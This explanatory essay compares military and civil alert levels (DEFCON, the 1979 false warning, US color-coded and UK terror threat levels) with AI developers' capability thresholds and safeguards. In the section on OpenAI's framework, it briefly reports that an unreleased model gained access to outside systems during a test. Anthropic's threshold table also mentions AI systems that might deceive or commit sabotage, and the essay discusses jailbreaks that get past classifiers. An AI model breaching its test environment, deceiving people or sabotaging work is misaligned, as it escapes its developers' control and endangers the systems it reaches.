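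The US government doesn't announce the current DEFCON level, and private websites publish estimates instead. One of them, Defcon Level, has a page titled "Current DEFCON Level 2026", which displays a DEFCON 3 image and advertises a "real-time threat assessment". The site also has a gold price tracker, a nuclear blast calculator and a shop.

In May 2025, when this site's estimate was also DEFCON 3, The Aviationist sent its readers there and reported that the estimate was based on the war in Ukraine and President Putin's order putting Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Both reasons concern Russia rather than anything observed about American forces. Putin had given the order more than three years earlier, and the United States had left its own nuclear alert level unchanged at the time.

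An outsider trying to work out the real DEFCON level would look for the preparations it requires. They might notice a few signs, such as cancelled leave, but would miss most. A list of the world's conflicts is much easier to compile and may even support a reasonable threat rating, but it can't show which plans US units are carrying out.

The site gives separate statuses for 11 US commands, which is closer to how DEFCON works than one number for the whole country. But nobody outside the government can check any of these statuses against the real levels.

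### The false warning of 9 November 1979

If DEFCON measured danger, it should have changed on 9 November 1979. That day NORAD's computers in Colorado displayed a Soviet attack of 1,400 ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared on screens at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.

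The attack was simulated by software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives this account, correcting press reports that blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

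Ten interceptors and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off, but neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board the command aircraft. Senior duty officers held an emergency conference, one step below the kind that would have included both men.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and warning satellites hadn't seen any launches. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), adding that the conference had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes,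 counting from when the test data appeared until NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered "increased alert measures" for any US nuclear forces. He didn't mention DEFCON, but raising it for those forces would have been such a measure. Some later accounts describe a much stronger reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Daryl Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert".

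Brown's version is more reliable. He reported to the president within two weeks, in a top-secret memo, and could question everyone involved. He did want to reassure Carter, and some crews may have gone to their stations after the preliminary warning without an order from above. But DEFCON almost certainly stayed where it was. Neither of the more dramatic accounts mentions a change, and Smithsonian magazine doesn't count 1979 among the four times the level was raised worldwide.

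People disagree about how close the false warning came to disaster. Brown found the episode reassuring overall because people had overridden a computer's mistake, though even by his account officers spent several minutes deciding whether a nuclear war had begun. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Sagan has argued that the same error could have gone much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

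DEFCON missed the most frightening minutes of a decade, which makes it a poor danger gauge, even if it may seem unfair to expect any level that people set by hand to follow a six-minute scare. It didn't need to follow the scare, because its purpose is to start preparations, some of which take days. The forces had other procedures for a sudden warning.

SAC used those procedures in June 1980, when a NORAD computer twice reported missiles that didn't exist. Its routine messages gave the number of missiles launched as 000, but a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so SAC received warnings of first 2 submarine missiles and then 200. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a step its 1964 checklist listed under DEFCON 1. The crews did this as a precaution against surprise, without any known change of DEFCON, and commanders called off further action when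 the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

One of the best-known stories about these alarms may have the wrong date. William Odom telephoned his boss, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to report that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, because PBS reports that the November warning appeared shortly before 9 a.m., and a later National Security Archive headline quotes Odom on the June conference call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

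DEFCON stayed the same during an apparent nuclear attack, yet it has gone up when nobody expected an attack on the United States. In October 1973, Kissinger's group raised it to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt.

### What a raised level is evidence of

People who treat DEFCON as a danger gauge are still partly right. Raising readiness costs money, disrupts training and wears people out, so commanders usually do it because they think the danger has grown. A rise is therefore evidence of their judgement, which may rest on intelligence the public can't see.

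How much the outsider has learned depends on how often commanders raise the level for other reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of danger after a rise = odds before × (chance of a rise if there is danger ÷ chance of a rise if there isn't)

Suppose one week in 20 is dangerous, and commanders raise the level in 80 percent of dangerous weeks and 10 percent of quiet ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. A rise is then 8 times as likely in a dangerous week as in a quiet one, and it lifts the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 30 percent. Now suppose commanders also raise the level for anniversaries, as signals to other governments or at random, so that it goes up in 40 percent of quiet weeks. A rise is then only twice as likely in a dangerous week, and the probability of danger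 after one is only about 10 percent. US Northern Command's random rises in FPCON, which it began in 2015, similarly make a rise weaker evidence of danger for anyone watching a base.

A rise in the level may also add nothing to what the public knows. When the Pentagon ordered DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001, television viewers already knew that the United States was under attack. The order was a response to those attacks, so it gave the public no further evidence of danger.

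An unchanged level is weak evidence of safety. Commanders may not have noticed the danger, or may think that moving forces would provoke an adversary. They may also have too little time to raise the level, as in November 1979.

### The color-coded US warning system

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a color-coded threat warning system that also recommended protective measures to federal agencies (Reese, *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a 2004 report for Congress).

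| Color | Name | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Severe | Severe risk of terrorist attacks |
| Orange | High | High risk |
| Yellow | Elevated | Significant risk |
| Blue | Guarded | General risk |
| Green | Low | Low risk |

"Risk" covered both how likely an attack was and how severe it would be. Federal agencies had to follow the system and write their own protective measures for each color, while states, cities and companies could choose whether to take part. The armed forces kept using their own system, FPCON.

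The national level never fell below yellow. By January 2004 officials had raised it to orange five times, for 98 days in all. The longest period ran from 17 March to 16 April 2003, as the United States invaded Iraq. The Department of Homeland Security, which took over the system in 2003, later changed the level for particular targets, including financial institutions in 2004. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain.

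GAO surveyed federal agencies and states about three of the orange periods. It found that 16 of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states had learned of at least one change from the media before the department told them. In May 2003 the media reported a rise before officials had decided on it. Local officials then had to answer calls from the public about an alert they knew nothing about.

When the official notice came, it often contained little that anyone could act on. In the last of the three periods, over Christmas and New Year 2003–04, only eight of 25 agencies received information about when an attack might come, and only seven received recommended measures for preventing one. Nearly all the agencies said knowing the timing would have helped. One agency increased security at all its facilities because it didn't know which were at risk. Lichtblau's *GAO Report Questions Value of Color-Coded Terror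 Warnings* reported that the system was too vague and confusing to help many state and local police prepare, and that GAO's findings led prominent members of Congress to call for an overhaul.

The average extra cost of an orange alert ranged from about $190 a day at some small agencies to about $3.7 million a day at the most expensive. GAO warned that these figures were imprecise. For the first two periods it studied, the total extra cost was less than 1 percent of the agencies' homeland security funding for the year. Most agencies kept their security high whatever the color, so they added few measures.

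Officials in Washington were vague because they often had no specific information to give, and because a public warning that named a target could lead terrorists to pick another. The notices also improved. Four agencies received information about specific sites or events in the spring of 2003, and eight did that winter.

One color both rated the threat and set the level of security, a problem that better notices couldn't fix. An official who thought an attack slightly more likely had to either go to orange, which asked the whole country to tighten its security, or avoid that expense by leaving the public rating too low. According to GAO, officials deciding whether to return to yellow considered both whether the time of the expected attack had passed and whether protective measures had reduced the threat. The lower color could therefore mean either that the terrorists had probably given up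 or that guards were doing their job well.

The department began to separate the two decisions. When the country returned to yellow on 9 January 2004, the department encouraged nuclear plants, transit systems and certain cities to keep their security high. Officials insisted that these places weren't at orange but at "heightened levels of security". One federal agency never heard whether this applied to Washington, D.C., and paid for another week of orange measures.

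The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that warnings include the nature, place and time of a threat, and advice on what to do. The Department of Homeland Security generally agreed, and GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented. In April 2011 the department replaced its color-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues alerts about particular threats, with an end date and advice, instead of keeping the country permanently at some level.

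### Separate threat and response levels in Britain

Britain publishes a rating of the terrorist threat and has a separate scale for protective measures. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a group of government intelligence analysts, sets the national threat level. The people responsible for a site apply a response level. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, guidance from the police and government, matches the two scales like this:

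| Threat level | Meaning | Usual response level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An attack is highly unlikely | Normal: routine security |
| Moderate | An attack is possible but not likely | Normal: routine security |
| Substantial | An attack is likely | Heightened: additional measures that a site can sustain |
| Severe | An attack is highly likely | Heightened: additional measures that a site can sustain |
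| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future | Exceptional: maximum security against specific threats |

The match is only a starting point, because the government's *Advice for security managers during a heightened threat level* also tells each site to consider its own vulnerability and risk, much as US base commanders do when they choose an FPCON.

On 30 April 2026 JTAC raised the threat level from substantial to severe, a day after a stabbing attack on Jewish people in Golders Green, north London. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) attributes the change partly to the attack and partly to a threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorists that had been growing for some time. JTAC now considered another attack highly likely within six months.

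Under ProtectUK's table, the usual response level stayed at heightened. Analysts could therefore tell the public that the danger had grown without ordering every office and shopping center to add guards. The government added protection where it thought the danger was greatest, with another £25 million for the security of Jewish communities, including more police patrols and more guards at synagogues. Under the US color system, officials could have expressed a similar change of judgement only by moving to a color with its own set of measures.

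The two British scales aren't fully independent, since a security manager normally considers the threat level first when setting the response level. A long spell at severe may also lead people to stop paying attention, whatever happens to the response level. But the threat level is meant to describe danger, so the public can read it that way. The banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026), a news item of 22 September, still showed the threat level as severe but showed no response level for any site. ProtectUK advises sites to keep their measures secret so that terrorists can't plan around them.

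## What AI developers' levels require them to have in place

Britain rates the terrorist threat on one scale and sets protective measures on another, and each site decides how to match them. AI developers' safety policies also have two parts, capability thresholds and safeguards, but the developer matches them in advance. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The safeguards are the protections the developer must have in place once a model can do it. Most large developers' policies have this structure, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research group METR.

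The threshold is a matter of measurement. The required safeguards are a posture, like the measures a commander orders at DEFCON 3.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023 and called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It modelled them on biosafety levels, the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, rather than on DEFCON. The comparison with DEFCON is still useful because biosafety levels are posture levels too. They run from 1 to 4 and set out the equipment and working practices a laboratory needs. At level 4, for example, many laboratories have staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply.

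Biologists rate the microbes separately, in four risk groups that don't always match the biosafety levels. HIV is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2, because testing blood involves much less of the virus than growing it does.

### Measuring a capability

Developers look for dangerous abilities with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do in a field such as biology or hacking. A model might fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly, so developers also try to draw out its best performance.

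Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, which were meant to give early warning. A model was supposed to trigger them when it had only a sixth of the "effective compute" needed to reach the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

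According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the rules in force in 2025 required the company to move to a higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof was therefore on the people who wanted weaker safeguards.

### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. It sets out the company's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The table below lists Anthropic's own plans.

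The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dating from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version that August, after an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during a test.

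Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company took additional precautions.

| Developer | Trigger | Safeguards required | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind | ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones | Release; security measures also protect the stored model |
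| Anthropic | A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on detecting the worst threats | Release; security measures also protect the stored model |
| Anthropic | AI systems with wide access and some capacity for deception could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A published account of the systems' abilities and tendencies, how staff monitor them, and the overall risk | Mainly internal use, for now |
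| Anthropic | AI can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automated research | Much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, tougher testing of safeguards, and external review | Training, internal use and release |
| OpenAI | High: a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Before release |
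| OpenAI | Critical: a model could open up new routes to severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | During development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Measures against theft and misuse, in proportion to the risk | Before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "CCL" refer to what a model can do, while Anthropic's "ASL-3" refers to the protections around it. A news report that treats High and ASL-3 as equivalent grades is therefore comparing a capability level that triggers protections with the protections themselves. Google DeepMind names its protections against theft separately, as "security levels." *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the new Security Level 2+ among the main improvements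 in the latest version of the framework.

Safeguards that begin at release can come too late, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves might copy it, or it might get into other organizations' computers during a test. OpenAI's Critical level covers development for this reason. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* put a model at that level for the first time.

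Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest to measure. It is met if AI replaces the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI runs at double its previous rate for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, normal progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and doubled progress is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the work may not produce twice the progress.

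Anthropic has revised this definition more than once since February 2026. The July version covers the case where AI tools speed up research but something else slows it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met, because the trend might continue. This is defensible, since the company wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, but it means that research could be heavily automated without crossing the threshold.

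### Activating ASL-3 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. All its earlier models had been under ASL-2. Under ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic thieves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. ASL-3 added protection against more sophisticated attackers, but not against those backed by a state.

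Its deployment standard covers misuse by customers. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. A plan from October 2024, still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), describes how they were meant to work. One classifier would update its score as Claude produced each piece of an answer, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. A cheaper model would also scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. If a user found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, staff would retrain the classifiers against it.

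Anthropic supports the classifiers by paying outsiders who find jailbreaks and following intelligence about people trying to misuse its models. It also exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, which could otherwise block ordinary questions from a laboratory developing a vaccine.

The security standard covers theft of a model's weights. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, highlights a limit on outgoing network traffic. Because a large model's weights are an enormous amount of data, the limit makes them slower to copy and gives security staff more time to notice a theft. The 2024 plan also required more than one person to approve access to the weights.

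Under the policy in force that month, ASL-3 did not require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger from this kind of model was a jailbreak that let large numbers of people use it without safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing it added little to that danger. This argument is reasonable for weapons that need many attempts by many people, but weaker if one buyer of a stolen model could do most of the damage.

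Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but began putting the protections in place because it expected later models to need them. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out that it would help someone make a weapon, and needed more study to reach a firm answer. Under the company's own rules, that uncertainty was a reason to move up to ASL-3.

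Waiting to find out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections would have meant either selling it with weaker ones or holding it back. Going ahead with ASL-3 also gave staff experience of running the safeguards before they were sure they needed them. The drawback is that a developer can adopt precautions instead of finding out whether they are needed. With the stronger protections in place, Anthropic had less reason to determine what Opus 4 could do, and outsiders who wanted to know how capable AI had become learned only that Anthropic was unsure.

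### How an AI level differs from a military one

A DEFCON order covers forces and a base commander's FPCON covers a place, but an ASL usually covers a model. Anthropic, for example, had Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at different levels on the same day. An ASL's security and deployment protections can also be required separately. In October 2024 Anthropic explained that a threshold might require the ASL-3 security standard or the ASL-3 deployment standard, whereas an order for DEFCON 3 triggers everything in the DEFCON 3 plans.

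Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an exception, because the company can cross it without any one model doing so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading rather than about that model.

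Military levels come down when a crisis ends, but a model keeps its abilities, so the reason for its safeguards lasts as long as people can use or steal it. Anthropic could lower a model's level if later tests showed that the model was well below the threshold, or if society became much better at stopping the weapons in question, but its current policy is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections over time.

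Developers therefore have to be able to sustain the safeguards indefinitely. A bomber crew can go without sleep for a day and a half because the alert will end, but a company can't run its filters on that kind of temporary effort. In this respect, ASL-3 is less like DEFCON 2 than like FPCON Alpha, which commanders must be able to maintain indefinitely.

The two kinds of level differ most clearly in timing. When SAC went to DEFCON 2 in 1962, it had most of the bombers, crews and checklists it needed and had to get them ready. An AI developer that reaches a new threshold may need safeguards that nobody has built. Anthropic's teams were developing the ASL-3 deployment safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the company activated them. Many but not all of the planned security measures were in place when ASL-3 was activated, so the full set took longer.

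Anthropic faced the same problem with a later model in November 2026. It delayed the start of training from November to January to improve its safeguards first, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This six-week delay was long for an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

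A developer therefore has to start building safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that requires them, so it needs to forecast when that will happen. Base commanders have a good forecast when a hurricane approaches, but AI developers have no comparable estimate. Anthropic tried to provide one with its factor of six but later dropped it.

One response is to routinely act early. Google DeepMind (2025) states that, as part of ordinary development, it applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields to monitor another set of abilities. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated research. It published the report because ruling the threshold out had become difficult and depended on more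 subjective judgements than it wanted.

The latest version of Anthropic's policy moves further from the military pattern. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Since February 2026, the company has kept ASLs to describe the protections on existing models but no longer uses them to prescribe controls for future ones, because it found lists of such controls too rigid. It now recommends that developers of future models make a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe, but doesn't specify how.

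NORAD did the opposite in 1958, when it fixed an alert standard for every condition in advance. It could do so because it knew what a fighter on five-minute alert looked like. Nobody knows in the same detail which defenses would contain a much more capable AI model, so a list written today might require the wrong things. But a list is easier to check than an argument, because an inspector can go through it item by item, as the Navy did after the attack on USS Cole. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

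### "ASL-3" as a grade of danger

People often take an ASL for a rating of the model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Opus 4 came out, said that test results "determine the risk level of the model". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* said that Anthropic "grades its models" on the ASL scale.

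Anthropic is partly responsible for this. In its first policy, "ASL" referred to models as well as safeguards, so "ASL-2 model" was correct. The October 2024 revision, which AI Productivity was reporting on, restricted the term to safeguards. The old usage survives because the label still appears next to a model's name, and because "Opus 4 is ASL-3" is shorter than "Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections".

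"Safety level" can also mislead in the other direction, because someone who hasn't read the policy could reasonably assume that a level 3 model is safer than a level 2 model, much as some people think DEFCON 5 is the most severe level.

Either reading can lead to a bad comparison between companies. Suppose two developers have models that could give equally useful help with a weapon. One puts ASL-3 protections around its model, and the other lets anyone download the weights. On a scale of danger, the first model would appear worse because it has a high level and the second has none, although the second is much easier to misuse. Amodei (2026) says more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

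Outsiders can infer from an ASL-3 label that Anthropic thought the model could at least possibly have dangerous abilities, because the company wouldn't normally accept the expense of ASL-3 for an obviously harmless model. With Opus 4, they could infer nothing more from the label.

In 2026 Anthropic began to use two other labels, CB-1 and CB-2, which do refer to what a model can do. They stand for Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, although the *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the thresholds without using the labels. A model crosses CB-1, which covers known kinds of weapons, if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

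CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model crosses CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist for the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it.

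A model could cross CB-1 and remain far below CB-2, because explaining a known method to a beginner is easier than doing the work of a leading specialist. Anthropic's plan uses ASL-3 protections as the baseline for both thresholds, and at CB-2 it would apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. Two models with very different abilities could therefore both have ASL-3 protections, and anyone who took the label as a measure of danger would rank them equally.

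The industry-wide recommendations differ more sharply between the two cases. They include precautions against opportunistic theft for CB-1, and for CB-2 they suggest security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, because a well-funded group would try harder to steal the model.

The CB labels describe what a model could contribute to an attack. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want a CB weapon, what else they would need to make it, and whether the safeguards hold.

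## Who sets an AI developer's level, who can rewrite it and who checks

A base commander ordered to FPCON Bravo follows a list of measures that others wrote and can't go below the regional command's minimum. An AI developer writes its own thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change both the thresholds and the safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, according to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company gave reasons for the change, and they may have been good. Unlike Anthropic, the captain of USS Cole had no power to change his list of safeguards, for example by removing fire hoses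 from the Bravo measures before the ship reached Aden. When he left out some of the measures, a Navy investigator counted the omissions against him.

Military commands do have some freedom of this kind. The Joint Chiefs defined DEFCON 3 in a few words and let each command write its own plan. But those commands still reported to the Joint Chiefs, whereas an AI company does not report to a higher headquarters.

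### Who decides inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff specialists draft a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of the company's models that it publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

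Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other companies have already created. Requiring their approval in that case is sensible, because any developer with a rival can make the same argument.

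The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and receives employees' reports that the company has broken it. Employees can report anonymously and can take complaints about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw it, but as Anthropic grew, it decided some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

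The Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gives it more power than its place in this procedure suggests. The founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In April 2026 the Trust also gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to get their way in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for a few months of tests.

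Such a dispute became more likely when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, because a delay can now lower the share price. But dissolving the Trust to release one model would be very public, and all the founders would have to take part.

OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave approval of response plans to internal councils, such as one for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people).

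In each company, the people who set the level also have to keep the business competitive. Military commanders also have reasons to avoid raising FPCON, since it takes away training time and annoys everyone at the gate, but they don't risk losing customers to a competitor.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In earlier policies, Anthropic pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the change affected how it would handle more capable models.

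Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused and the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company claimed only that this was likely enough to prepare for, not that it had already happened.

A second reason was that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be vague. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, which was hard to do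 while it was unsure whether it had reached one.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements. It cited a report by RAND, which called the most demanding of its five security levels "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Anthropic saw little prospect of help from Washington, where interest had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

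GovAI also reports the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. The US color-coded terrorism warnings had the same weakness, since a higher rating also meant more spending on security. Removing the automatic consequence makes it easier to assess a model honestly, but it also means that the assessment may not lead to any action.

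Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was tying its own hands.

The policy's text supports him. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that this exception was in a footnote.

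But Anthropic's employees seem to have described the policy in stronger terms. One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that employees had called it an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject and had invited the critic to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay in two parts, asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who acted on its promises. A footnote is a poor answer to anyone who took a job there, or argued against stricter laws, because they believed in the pledge.

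GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, worried most about losing the signal that a pledge to pause provides. A company that keeps such a pledge shows that it takes the danger seriously enough to lose money, and it can expect public anger and perhaps regulation if it breaks the pledge. A company that reported an unacceptably high risk while defending a release wouldn't draw the same attention. They also feared that other developers, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

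They still ended up with a more favorable view than they had started with, mainly because they thought the new Risk Reports and published safety goals would make the company more open. The loss of the pledge also worried them less than it worried some others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They thought it was better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one the company wouldn't follow. This is persuasive about Anthropic's honesty but less reassuring about the risk, which is the same whether or not the company is candid about it.

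Anthropic's policy now promises delays in two situations. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automated research:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |

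Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about.

Anthropic said explicitly in April 2026 that it can still pause when no rule requires it. It did so in November, postponing training of its next model for at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. This is the best evidence that Anthropic is still willing to wait after dropping the pledge. But the company chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay at all.

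### OpenAI and the Critical level for Astra

OpenAI's change of level in August 2026 was faster. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

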